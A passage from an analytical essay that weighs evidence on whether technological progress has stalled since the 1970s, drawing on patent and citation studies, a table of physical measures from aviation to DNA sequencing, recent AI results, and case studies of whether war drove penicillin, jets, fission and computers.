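importance = total similarity to patents of the next 10 years ÷ total similarity to patents of the previous 5 years

A patent with a total of 60 for later patents and 20 for earlier ones scores 3. A patent with 60 for both scores only 1, because it belongs to a technology that was already common. Kelly and colleagues removed the average score for each year, called the top 10 per cent of all patents breakthroughs, and counted them per head of the American population.

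The count shows three waves:

- 1870 to 1880, with the telephone, electric lighting and better railways
- 1920 to 1935, with plastics and other chemicals
- from 1985 to the end of the data, with computing, genetics and telecommunications

Hanlon's Golden Quarter falls entirely between the second and third waves. Some patents from those years score highly, including Enrico Fermi's on the nuclear reactor, the first oral contraceptive and Robert Noyce's microchip. But breakthroughs were less frequent per head than in the 1920s and early 1930s, which agrees with Smil's view that most of the basic inventions came earlier. The third wave begins in the middle of the supposed slowdown, which contradicts premise 1, at least for patented inventions.

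The measure has passed some reasonable tests. Kelly and colleagues collected about 250 historically important patents, which ranked on average at the 74th percentile by their measure and at the 54th by citations. Yet the measure put Morse code and pasteurisation in the bottom fifth. It also gives every patent the same ten years to have an effect, which makes old and recent patents easier to compare but undervalues inventions that took longer to catch on. Achievements that led to few patents, such as the eradication of smallpox, hardly count.

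The third wave is the least certain. Americans took out many more patents per head after 1980, which would normally put more patents above any fixed threshold even if the typical patent were no better. Firms also began to patent software more often, and Kelly and colleagues warn that an early software patent may look influential only because many similar ones followed.

The choice of text-analysis method could also matter. Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, measured how similar American patents have been to one another over nearly two centuries. Weighted word counts, related to the method Kelly's team adapted, showed patents becoming more alike, while a neural language model showed them becoming less alike by about the same amount. The researchers tested several methods on cases where the patent office had found two inventors claiming the same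 invention, and the language model did much better.

This does not disprove the three waves. Kelly's measure compares each patent's similarity to later patents with its similarity to earlier ones, so a gradual drift affects both and its effect partly cancels out. Ganguli and colleagues accept that breakthroughs have increased. But the size of each wave may depend on the method, and recalculating the waves with the language model would show by how much.

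### The disruption index

Another group of studies asks whether new work replaces what came before or builds on it. They use a citation measure called the disruption index. For any paper or patent, it looks at later works that cite it, its predecessors (the works in its own reference list) or both:

disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later works that cite the paper but not its predecessors, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the predecessors. The index runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later researchers cite the paper and no longer cite the work it built on.

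If 30 later works cite only the paper, 60 cite only its predecessors and 10 cite both, the score is (30 − 10) / 100, or 0.2. The score would be 1 if all 100 cited only the paper and −1 if all 100 cited both. A paper with a negative score can still be valuable, because science also advances when researchers extend and strengthen existing ideas.

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents had become less disruptive over time. Their result drew wide attention because it seemed to show that science was in decline.

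Holst and colleagues objected that faulty records create the decline. If a database has no reference list for a paper, the paper has no recorded predecessors, so B and R are both zero. In the example above, all 40 works that cite the paper would count towards F, and the paper's score would rise from 0.2 to 1. If such gaps are more common in older records, older papers will look more disruptive than they were.

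Park and colleagues replied in 2025 with an analysis of 22 million papers and 2.9 million patents. They used their critics' data, measure and statistical model, and still found a statistically significant decline. With so many papers, even a tiny trend would be significant, so the size of the decline matters more. They say it is as large as the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize, but that is a large decline only if the index clearly separates Nobel papers from ordinary ones. Missing references probably exaggerate the decline, but the reply makes it unlikely that they explain all of it.

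Changes in how much researchers cite can also lower the index. If later authors cite older work more heavily, R in the example might rise from 60 to 160, and the score would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 even though the paper's own citations had not changed. Petersen and colleagues (2025) studied 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and found that, after statistical controls, the trend was no larger than noise.

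*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, most of which found a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of its five authors, so it isn't an independent assessment of their work. The team started with works that cite any of four papers, two of which Funk had co-written, and added others by hand. Twenty of the studies used the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph, so any faults in it would affect all twenty.

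Some of the studies don't use citations, so they are more useful for answering Holst. Bowen and colleagues analysed the text of American patents and found that average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Other studies examine how often firms displace their rivals. A few are less convincing. The inventory counts a study of mobile phones as evidence of decline, but the study's main finding is that companies' first product lines scored highest, which could reflect the age of the companies rather than a change in the industry.

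Wu and colleagues also list exceptions. Disruption in AI research has risen since 2014, and highly disruptive patents recovered after 2008, especially in information technology. They argue that a fault in the data would not produce such differences between fields. This is reasonable, though record quality may also differ between fields.

The timing of the decline does not fit the stagnation thesis. A study of 647,000 papers in physics journals found that disruption had been falling since the 1940s. Wu and colleagues, replying to Petersen, point out that the steepest fall came between 1945 and 1990, before Petersen's data begin. By this measure, much of the fall happened during the Golden Quarter. Either that period was less inventive than its admirers believe, or the disruption index is a poor guide to the pace of technology. The index is not evidence for a break in the 1970s in either case.

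### A falling average and a steady number

Average disruption can fall while the number of disruptive papers stays the same. Li and colleagues (2025) examined 41 million papers from 1965 to 2020. The share with a disruption score above zero fell from nearly 50 per cent to under 20 per cent, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about level, as Park, Leahey and Funk had also found.

The share of papers that are highly disruptive can fall even if their number stays the same. If a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and 50 are highly disruptive, their share is 5 per cent. If the field grows to 10,000 papers a year and still produces 50, the share drops to 0.5 per cent.

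A steady count will disappoint anyone who expected more researchers to make more major discoveries, and it fits the view that each one now takes more effort. But it does not show that major discoveries have become less frequent. If Holst is right about missing references, some older papers received high scores by mistake, and the true count may even have risen.

The distinction may also reconcile two results about patents that seem to conflict. Bowen's team found that the average patent's disruptive potential fell steeply, while Kelly's team found more breakthroughs per person after 1985. Both can be right if ordinary patents grew in number faster than important ones.

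The number of papers is now growing very fast. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before journals publish them, roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. In October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, its announcement, called a stopgap in response to AI. If the number of highly disruptive papers stayed the same over those two years, their share would have roughly halved.

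## What stopped and what advanced since 1980, technology by technology

Physical measures, such as aircraft speed and the number of deaths from heart disease, are a more direct test of the stagnation thesis than patent counts. For many technologies, these measures go back to the 1970s.

| Measure | About 1970–80 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner cruising speed | 525 knots (Boeing 707) | 480–510 knots |
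| Fuel per tonne-kilometre, new jets (1970 = 100) | 100 | 57 (2024) |
| Airline deaths per trillion passenger-km | 3,218 (1970) | 40 (2019) |
| Nuclear reactors begun, worldwide | 44 (1976) | 9 (2024) |
| World cereal yield, tonnes per hectare | 2.2 (1980) | 4.2 (2022) |
| US cancer deaths per 100,000, age-adjusted | 208 (1980) | 142 (2023) |
| US heart-disease deaths per 100,000, age-adjusted | 412 (1980) | 162 (2023) |
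| New drugs per research dollar (1980 = 100) | 100 | about 10 (2010), roughly level since |
| Cost of 1 kg to low orbit, 2021 dollars | about $5,400 (Saturn V) | about $1,500 (Falcon Heavy) |
| Crewed flights beyond low orbit | 9 (1968–72) | 1 (2026) |
| Solar panels, per watt, inflation-adjusted | about $100 (1976) | about $0.30 (2023) |
| Lithium-ion batteries, per kWh | not on sale; about $7,500 in 1991 | about $110 (2025) |
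| DNA sequencing | a virus of 5,386 letters (1977) | a human genome of 3 billion letters for about $500 (2022) |
| Transistors in a leading processor | 2,300 (1971) | 208 billion (2024) |

Four of the fourteen measures got worse and ten improved, which is enough to reject a general stall but not a slowdown. A 2014 post on the blog Slate Star Codex disputed the stagnation thesis by listing many advances since 1969, from MRI scanners to artificial cochleae. A reader objected that the post never compared those 45 years with the previous 45. The same objection applies to the table, so the earlier trend matters for each measure that has one.

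### Aviation

Airliners have become slightly slower since the 1960s, mainly to save fuel, as aeronautics professor Mark Drela explains in MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* Modern engines have air intakes nearly 10 feet across and send up to 93 per cent of the air around the turbine instead of through it. These engines burn less fuel for the same thrust but work best at lower speeds. A slower aircraft's wings can also be swept back less, which makes it lighter and cheaper.

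Speed is still the clearest slowdown in the table. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 180 knots. Airliner speeds nearly tripled over the next 22 years, up to the 707's entry into service, and ordinary airliners have not become faster since. Concorde flew at just over twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it served a small market, and many countries banned supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Thiel told The Harvard Salient that travel had been getting faster since the sailing ships of the sixteenth century and peaked with Concorde. He added that airport security has made journeys considerably slower than in the 1990s.

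Fuel efficiency improved for much longer. Hameed and Rutherford (2025), in *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, found that new jets in 2024 burned 43 per cent less fuel per tonne-kilometre than those of 1970, a gain of about 1 per cent a year. They assumed standard seating and loads, so the figure excludes airlines' savings from filling more seats. Most of the improvement came from entirely new designs, each about 15 per cent better than the aircraft it replaced.

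That improvement stopped in about 2020. Manufacturers had begun fitting new engines to old airframes, and ICCT, the research group that published the paper, says that certifications of new types fell from six a year in the late 1990s to less than one a year after 2020. Apart from Boeing's 777X, no manufacturer has committed to a new type before 2035. This stagnation is real, but it began nearly half a century too late to support the claim that progress slowed in the 1970s.

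Flying also became far safer. The aviation blogger Javier (2020), in *Aviation safety evolution (2019 update)*, calculated the 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger-kilometre from five-year averages. That measure falls when flights get longer, even if each flight is just as risky, because most crashes happen near take-off or landing. Deaths per boarding avoid this problem, and they still fell 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. The risk halved about once a decade. Arnold Barnett, who led the research, credits training and safety agencies as well as devices such as collision-avoidance systems, so technology explains only part of the improvement.

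The latest year, 2025, was slightly worse. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counted 387 deaths, or 78 per billion passengers, up from 65 per billion in 2024. A single crash caused 260 of the 387 deaths. The 2025 rate is about 1 death in 13 million boardings, so it hardly changes the trend.

### Energy and space

Nuclear construction has slowed sharply since the 1970s. Builders started 44 reactors worldwide in 1976. In 2024 they started nine, most of them in China. The two newest reactors in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost some $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. Nuclear power's share of world electricity peaked at about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s and has since fallen to about 9 per cent.

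Solar panels, by contrast, have become more than 99 per cent cheaper since the 1970s. Bell Labs made the first practical silicon cell in 1954, in the middle of the Golden Quarter, but in the 1970s panels were still so expensive that they were useful mainly on satellites and in remote places. Lithium-ion batteries have become about 98 per cent cheaper since Sony first sold them in 1991.

The cost of reaching orbit rose before it fell. CSIS estimates it at about $5,400 per kilogram for the Saturn V, $65,400 for the Space Shuttle and $1,500 for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, all in 2021 dollars. NASA flew the shuttle for thirty years, until 2011, though it cost about twelve times as much per kilogram as the Saturn V it had replaced. In 2005, observers had good reason to see decline in spaceflight. Most of the recovery came later, when SpaceX built cheaper rockets and learned to reuse them.

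Nine Apollo missions took astronauts to the Moon or around it between 1968 and 1972. Nobody has landed there since, and nobody left low Earth orbit again until NASA's Artemis II carried four people around the Moon in April 2026. Slate Star Codex argues that the landings stopped because the United States had beaten the Soviet Union and had no other reason to pay for them. If so, the gap reflects a lack of government interest more than technical limits. This explanation is convincing for the Moon but less so for launch costs, because satellite owners were always willing to pay for a cheaper rocket.

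### Crops and medicine

The world's farmers harvested about 1.4 tonnes of cereals per hectare in 1961, 2.2 in 1980 and 4.2 in 2022. Yields rose by roughly 40 kilograms per hectare a year before 1980 and by nearly 50 a year after, but the growth rate fell from about 2.4 to 1.5 per cent a year. Philippon found the same pattern in productivity, with yearly gains staying about the same size while the growth rate falls. Some of the later gain in yields came from farmers in poorer countries adopting seeds and fertiliser that already existed.

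Progress against heart disease was fastest after 1980, during the supposed stagnation, and slowed only after 2010. The age-adjusted American death rate from the disease fell by 16 per cent between 1950 and 1970 and by 37 per cent between 1980 and 2000. It fell faster still in the following decade, but by only about 10 per cent between 2010 and 2023.

Not all of that came from technology. Hanlon attributes most recent gains in lifespan to people quitting smoking, eating better and taking blood-pressure drugs, and he finds this disappointing. Gizmodo's reply to his essay objects that healthier habits are progress too. They are, but a test of technology should count only some of the causes of longer life. Blood-pressure drugs, statins (cholesterol drugs first approved in 1987) and the stents that hold arteries open count, while decisions to stop smoking mostly don't.

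Drug research has become much less efficient. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. At that rate, the same spending would have produced about a tenth as many drugs in 2010 as in 1980. But the decline was already under way throughout the Golden Quarter, so it isn't evidence that progress slowed afterward. Patients also benefit from the number of new drugs, whatever each one cost to develop, and American regulators approved 50 in 2024, well above the usual figure for the 1970s.

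### Hanlon's examples in 2026

Hanlon wrote in 2014 that gene therapy was not yet in routine use. That is still true for most diseases, but no longer for a few. American regulators approved a gene therapy for a rare inherited form of blindness in 2017. In 2019 they approved one for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease of infants, and doctors have since used it to treat several thousand children. In 2023 they approved one for sickle-cell disease that uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Some of these treatments cost more than $2 million per patient.

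Hanlon's remark that we still drive cars powered by petrol or diesel is true of most cars on the road but is becoming less true of new ones. More than one in five new cars sold worldwide in 2024 was electric, counting plug-in hybrids, and in China it was nearly half. Electric cars still made up only about 4 per cent of those on the road at the end of that year, because cars last a long time.

He was already wrong about cancer in 2014. He cites a 5 per cent fall in the American cancer death rate between 1950 and 2005, but the rate rose to a peak of about 215 per 100,000 in 1991, largely because of smoking, and then fell 14 per cent by 2005. By 2023 it was about a third below the peak.

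Hanlon also claimed that, for most cancers, a patient's chances in 2014 were not much better than in 1974. Five-year survival among American patients, relative to similar people without cancer, rose from about 50 per cent in the mid-1970s to about 70 per cent. This measure exaggerates the gain, because if a scan finds a tumour three years earlier and the patient dies on the same day as before, recorded survival still rises by three years. Death rates, which don't have this fault, also fell, although less smoking and earlier detection explain much of the drop. Hanlon's phrase "spectacular failure" is too harsh, but nobody has found a general cure.

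Several of his other examples have held up better. The flight from London to New York is no shorter, and no supersonic airliner is in service. There has been no second Green Revolution, if that means a sudden jump in yields. He wrote that doctors had no real idea how to treat dementia, and they still have little to offer. Lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug that American regulators fully approved in 2023, is a small start. It slowed patients' decline by 27 per cent over 18 months in its main trial.

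### Bits and atoms

A narrower version of the stagnation thesis exempts computing. In Fortune (2014), Thiel says the previous 40 years brought "enormous progress in the world of bits", meaning software and communications, but much less in the world of atoms. The magazine lists energy, transport, biotechnology, disease prevention and space travel as the fields he finds disappointing. He told The Harvard Salient in 2026 that "technology" in 1967 meant rockets, supersonic aircraft, new crops and new medicines as well as computers, but now usually means computers alone.

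Computing advanced faster than any other technology. The number of transistors in a leading processor doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2024. But clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second, rose quickly until about 2005 and has risen slowly since, and engineers have sought extra computing power by running more operations at the same time.

The table doesn't support the second half of Thiel's contrast as he stated it. Solar panels, batteries and DNA sequencing are physical technologies, and all three improved enormously. The price of solar panels had already fallen about 99 per cent from its 1976 level when *Fortune* published his remark. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and a few thousand dollars by 2014.

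Thiel has two good replies. The first is that some of this physical progress drew on progress in computing, since solar cells are made of the same material as computer chips and modern sequencing machines depend on computers to assemble millions of short DNA fragments. The first reply doesn't apply to batteries, where the main advances were in chemistry and manufacturing. The second is that the improvements are mostly in components. A cheaper solar panel delivers the same electricity as a coal plant, while a faster aircraft or a cure for dementia would give people something they have never had. This is a fair description of energy, but it doesn't fit heart disease or air safety, where the improvements keep more people alive.

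*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) disputes another part of the narrower thesis, that progress in digital technology is minor. It argues that the internet and AI are not trivial, and that small advances and new combinations of existing ones often add up to a transformation.

### AI

AI is the largest recent advance, and three results from October and November 2026 go well beyond consumer software. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Anthropic's AI model, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI newsletter, November 2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct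 the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed the result by computer (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Mathematicians had been trying to prove the conjecture for 167 years, including throughout the Golden Quarter.

In a second result, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins, a job scientists usually give to specialised software (*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, November 2026). Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026), which summarises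 a news report in *Nature*. Binding to a target is an early step toward a drug, and most such candidates never become one.

The third is in software security. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. Verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, took human experts 20 person-years. The two jobs aren't equal, because the seL4 proof covers whether the whole core behaves as specified, while Claude's proofs cover particular security properties. For example, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

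These results make it hard to describe the present as a time of minor refinements. They are weaker evidence against the view that software has advanced faster than physical technology, since two of the three are in mathematics and software. The protein result is the exception, and a better test will be whether AI speeds up other physical inventions.

### Crawford and Ricón

Two writers have examined progress sector by sector and reached opposite conclusions. Jason Crawford argues that progress has slowed in a 2021 essay on his blog, The Roots of Progress. A timeline of major inventions persuaded him more than productivity statistics did. He sorted the inventions into manufacturing and construction, agriculture, energy, transport, information and medicine.

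He found fundamental advances mainly in manufacturing, energy and transport during the first phase of industrialisation, and in every sector during the second, which ended around the middle of the twentieth century. Advances in the second phase included electricity, oil, the car, the aeroplane, synthetic fertiliser, radio and the germ theory of disease. He found only one revolution since about 1970, in information. Other sectors kept improving, but without anything as important as a new kind of engine or vehicle. He saw the nearest candidates as container shipping, which did nothing for passengers, and genetic engineering, which had yet to reach its potential.

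Lists of recent gadgets do little to weaken Crawford's argument, because he accepts them all and counts how many sectors they cover. Its weakness is that he has to decide what counts as fundamental. His second phase also lasted longer than the half-century since 1970, so more inventions had time to appear and prove their importance. Electric cars and gene therapies have spread since he wrote, and he might reasonably add one or both to his list. AI would not change his count much, however large its effects, because it belongs to the one sector he already credits.

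Strange Loop Canon's *Isolated narratives of progress*, a reply to Crawford, offers another explanation for the same pattern. Each technology tends to follow an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. Overall progress is the sum of many such curves, and it can seem to pause while the newer technologies are still too weak to help one another. Batteries are a reasonable example, since they improved for years in phones and laptops before they were cheap enough for cars. The author admits the idea is speculative. It is also hard to disprove, because a supporter can always say the next curves are about to rise.

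José Luis Ricón argues against a slowdown on his blog, Nintil. In 2016 he gathered charts of how particular technologies had performed over many decades, including boilers, steam engines, solar cells, car fuel economy and computer chips. Some measures, such as aircraft speed, had stagnated, and the cost of each new drug had risen, but many technologies kept improving and there was no general break in 1970. He quotes a study of energy technologies by Koh and Magee (2008), who found such steady improvement over the decades that they doubted whether distinct revolutionary periods had existed.

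Ricón's charts are strong evidence against a simultaneous slowdown in existing technologies. He concedes that they can't show whether fewer new kinds of technology are appearing, because a technology that has just been invented has no trend to plot. He also thinks each technology improves at a steady rate until it reaches a limit and another takes over. If so, his charts would keep showing steady improvement for years after replacements stopped arriving. His sample is probably also biased, because engineers are more likely to keep long records of technologies that people still use and improve.

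Another problem, raised by a reader of the post, is that many of the charts show performance without cost. An extremely efficient car may be a poor way to get to work if it is very expensive. Unlike Concorde, solar panels easily justify their cost.

In a later essay, Nintil's *The Great Stagnation*, Ricón accepts that TFP growth slowed but calls the idea of a "great stagnation" misleading because it encourages people to look for a single cause. He prefers to ask why each field is fast or slow. Flying cars, for example, face heavy batteries, noise, a shortage of landing places and aviation rules, and they may never be cheap enough to be worth having. This approach is useful to someone trying to build a flying car, but it doesn't explain why so many fields slowed together, if they did.

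Crawford and Ricón disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Crawford counts new kinds of technology, while Ricón measures improvements in existing ones, so fewer new kinds could be appearing while existing ones improve as fast as before.

### How to weight the fields

Any overall verdict on technological progress depends on how much weight each field gets. Suppose that computing, transport and energy each improve by 3 per cent a year, and that computing then speeds up to 30 per cent while the other two stop improving. With equal weights, average progress rises from 3 to 10 per cent a year. If the fields are instead weighted by how much people spend on them, and computing gets 5 per cent of the spending, average progress falls to 1.5 per cent.

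Economists weight each industry's productivity gains by spending, which is sensible for explaining incomes. A reader of Ricón's post illustrated the effect of this weighting with an example from farming. If agriculture was 60 per cent of an eighteenth-century economy and grain was 60 per cent of agriculture, a 5 per cent productivity gain in growing grain raised productivity in the whole economy by 1.8 per cent. The same gain in an industry that makes up 10 per cent of a modern economy adds only 0.5 per cent.

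But weighting by spending also gives less weight to technologies that have already improved a lot. People in rich countries spend a small share of their income on food partly because farming improved so much, so further improvements in farming now count for less. The same is true of lighting and computing power.

Ranking technologies by lives saved gives a very different order. About 680,000 Americans died of heart disease in 2023, and at the age-adjusted death rate of 1980 the number would have been about 1.7 million. By this measure, avoiding a million deaths in one year far outweighs the hours lost to slower Atlantic flights. Crawford's method gives each of his six sectors a similar weight, so one revolution in information looks like little progress, but someone who split information into computing, the internet, mobile phones and AI would count four revolutions.

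Even the choice of rows affects what a reader concludes from the table. Aviation has three rows, one showing a decline and two showing improvements, and it would look like a failure if the table included only the decline. No choice of rows is neutral, because the importance of each row depends on what a person wants from technology, such as higher incomes, longer lives or a trip to the Moon.

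## What it means for war to drive an invention, tested on cases

Premise 3 of the popular argument is that war, the Cold War and the space race caused the fast progress of the mid-twentieth century. The claim that war drove an invention can mean at least four things, each implying something different about what would have happened without the war.

- War produced the idea. Without it, nobody would have had the idea for decades, if ever.
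- War brought an existing idea forward. Without it, the same technology would have arrived later.
- War paid for scaling up. Without it, the technology would have worked in a laboratory but stayed scarce or expensive until somebody else paid to develop it.
- War turned research towards some fields and away from others. Without it, the same scientists would have discovered other things, and anyone counting the gains from war has to subtract those.

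The claim about ideas is the easiest to check, because it fails if someone had the idea before the military took an interest. The claim about timing depends on whether anyone else was close to the same invention, and the claim about scale depends on whether anyone else had the money to develop it that far. The claim about direction is the hardest to check, because there is no record of research that nobody started.

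### Ruttan's six technologies

Vernon Ruttan's book *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) makes the fullest argument for military spending as a source of modern technology. It studies general-purpose technologies, which much of the economy uses and which prompt further inventions. In a lecture of the same title, Ruttan (2006) discussed six: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. He argued that each would have reached the market much later without military research and, above all, military purchases.

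Purchases matter because early versions of a technology are expensive and become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Suppose the first 1,000 units of a component cost $100 each, the cost falls by 20 per cent whenever total output doubles, and civilian customers will pay no more than $40. Total output has to double a little over four times, to about 17,000 units, before the cost falls to $40 and civilians start buying. An air force that needs the component enough to pay almost any price can buy those units and so open the civilian market.

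Semiconductors fit this pattern well. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for better telephone equipment. By 1953 the US Army was paying for about half of the laboratory's transistor development, and in 1960 defence-related buyers still accounted for almost 80 per cent of semiconductor sales.

Ruttan doubted that such a push would come again. After the Cold War, American forces concentrated on shorter-term needs, and military purchases fell to less than half of their 1985 peak. Mergers cut the number of contractors with sales above $1 billion from fifteen in 1993 to four in 1996. He didn't expect private firms to take over, because few can wait ten or twenty years for a return. He thought it "may" take a major war, or the threat of one, to produce new technologies of this importance, but he was sceptical that even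 a war would succeed.

Ruttan forecast half a century of incremental change. The rise of AI counts against this, since private companies have paid for most of the scaling up, although the Pentagon had supported AI research since the 1960s. He admitted that if he had written in the mid-1970s, he would have missed the importance of the research that led to the internet.

### Whether it has to be war

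Ruttan's argument is incomplete without a reason why governments mostly don't buy early technology in peacetime, when they could. Cowen (2014), in a *New York Times* column, suggests that they lack urgency in peacetime. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, used 0.4 per cent of American output at its peak and took six years by his count. He contrasts it with the replacement for New York's Tappan Zee Bridge, which people were already discussing in the 1970s and which would open in 2017 at the earliest.

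The bridge is a poor comparison, because engineers already knew how to build one and the delay was political. Cowen's historical evidence is more relevant. He cites a paper by Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng, who argue that European states invested in technology because they feared their neighbours. China, whose main threat came from one side, centralised its government for defence, which helped at first but later held it back. Cowen isn't recommending war, however, and says that 2 per cent growth in a largely peaceful world has big advantages over 4 per cent with many more war deaths.

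Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR) in Washington, replied the next day in CEPR's *Does the Right Hold the Economy Hostage to Advance Its Militarist Agenda?* (2014). He accepts Cowen's history but draws a different lesson. He says liberals have long supported government research for its own sake, while conservatives have gone along with it only when it served national defence. On this view, the obstacle is one party's politics, and governments could fund the same research without a war.

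Baker is right that the technology doesn't require a war, but his account of the politics is too simple. A largely Republican-controlled Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, between 1998 and 2003. Ruttan found that farming and health were the two fields in which civilian programmes had kept political support. He thought the most important new technology of the early twenty-first century would be biotechnology, which foundations and civilian agencies had funded for decades. Fear of disease may therefore win public money much as fear of an enemy does.

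In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), the economist Mariana Mazzucato argues more broadly that governments take early risks that private investors avoid. She traces the main technologies in the iPhone, including GPS and the touch screen, to public funding. In a passage quoted in Nintil's *Is war necessary for economic growth?*, she cites Ruttan's work as evidence that large, long-term government investment lay behind almost every general-purpose technology of the past century. But Ruttan's evidence is mostly about military budgets, and he doubted that American politicians would support civilian programmes capable of the same results.

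Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi, in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), object that paying for one ingredient of a product is not the same as creating it, and that officials seldom foresaw the uses that made the research they funded valuable. Semiconductor lasers are a good example. According to The American Interest, the Pentagon funded early work on them in the 1960s because it wanted infrared battlefield searchlights, and they became essential to fibre-optic communications. The objection weakens the idea of the state as a far-sighted entrepreneur more than the claim that public money sped up technology, since the lasers were useful whether or not anyone had planned that use.

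### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin eleven years before the war, and the work that turned it into a drug was not a military project. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began it at Oxford in the late 1930s as a study of natural substances that kill bacteria, partly funded by the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity. Other researchers were making progress against the same infections. The German company Bayer had sold a synthetic antibacterial drug since 1935, and in 1939 René Dubos, a microbiologist in New York, extracted an antibiotic from soil bacteria, though it was too poisonous to inject.

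The war mattered most for penicillin's production. Oxford's first patient, a policeman, began to recover in February 1941 but died after the drug ran out. Florey took the mould to the United States that summer, and a government agricultural laboratory in Illinois worked out how to grow far more of it. The US government then coordinated the drug companies and helped pay for factories, and American output rose more than 300-fold between 1943 and 1945.

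Companies would have pursued such a valuable drug in peacetime too, but with less money and less reason to share their methods, so penicillin would probably have been delayed by several years. The wartime programme also spent heavily on a failed attempt to make penicillin synthetically. Hundreds of chemists worked on it without finding a practical method, and nobody managed a full synthesis until 1957.

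### The jet engine

Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany invented the jet engine independently, and Ruttan notes that both began with their own resources. Britain's Air Ministry found Whittle's proposal too radical, so he started a company with the help of two former air force officers. The aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel backed von Ohain, whose engine powered the first jet flight on 27 August 1939, five days before Germany invaded Poland. NACA, the American government's aviation research agency, doubted that jets were practical, and the first American jets used British technology.

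In *Review article* (2007), a critical review of Ruttan's book, the economist Jurgen Brauer concludes that the armed forces were technological Luddites here. This is fair for the 1930s, but not for the next two decades. American airlines had shown little interest in radically new engines, and manufacturers and air forces needed more than ten years of experience before jets were reliable and efficient enough for them. In the late 1940s Boeing doubted that airline sales would cover the cost of developing a jet airliner. An Air Force order for a tanker that could refuel bombers in flight solved that problem, and the airliner became the 707.

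Engineers knew in the 1930s that propeller aircraft were nearing their limits, so airlines would probably have adopted jets eventually. Military funding made this happen sooner, though nobody can say by how much. Brauer also suggests that without that funding, passengers might now travel by airship. This is his least convincing alternative, because the fastest passenger airships reached only about 70 knots, less than half the speed of a DC-3.

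### Nuclear fission

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, split the uranium atom in December 1938 during ordinary research. Within months, teams in Paris and New York had found that fission releases neutrons that could split more atoms and keep the reaction going. In May 1939 the Paris team, under Frédéric Joliot-Curie, applied for patents on producing energy this way. The idea of nuclear power therefore predates the war by a few months.

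Ruttan still considers nuclear power his clearest case, the one technology that would not have been developed at all without military money. He argues that without the bomb, the United States would not have built plants to enrich uranium, and that without enriched uranium, it would probably not have built reactors for submarines or power stations. The first American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, grew directly out of the navy's submarine programme. Chauncey Starr, an experienced observer of the industry, thought that peacetime research would have produced mainly small reactors to make isotopes for medicine and industry.

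The argument holds for the American design, but not every reactor needs enriched uranium. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, ran on natural uranium, as did early British and Canadian power stations. Britain and Canada had also entered the field through wartime research, so their power stations aren't evidence of what would have happened in peace. But because enrichment was not essential, nuclear power without the war would more likely have started later and more slowly than not at all.

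Fission is also the best example among the five cases of military needs changing a technology's direction. The navy wanted a compact reactor that would fit in a submarine, and American electricity companies adopted similar water-cooled designs. By the mid-1960s the companies had largely stopped experimenting with other types. Ruttan thinks that if the United States had developed nuclear power more slowly in the 1950s and 1960s, it might now be better placed to use it. If he is right, military urgency brought nuclear power early but also helped cause the later collapse in reactor construction.

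### The electronic computer

Several people were building digital computers before any army asked for one. The engineer Konrad Zuse finished a mechanical machine in his parents' Berlin flat in 1938. John Atanasoff, a physicist at what is now Iowa State University, designed an electronic one in 1937 and demonstrated a version by 1940, but it could only solve systems of equations. The US Army paid for ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. Its builders started it to calculate the paths of shells and unveiled it in 1946. Its first program was a simulation for the hydrogen bomb.

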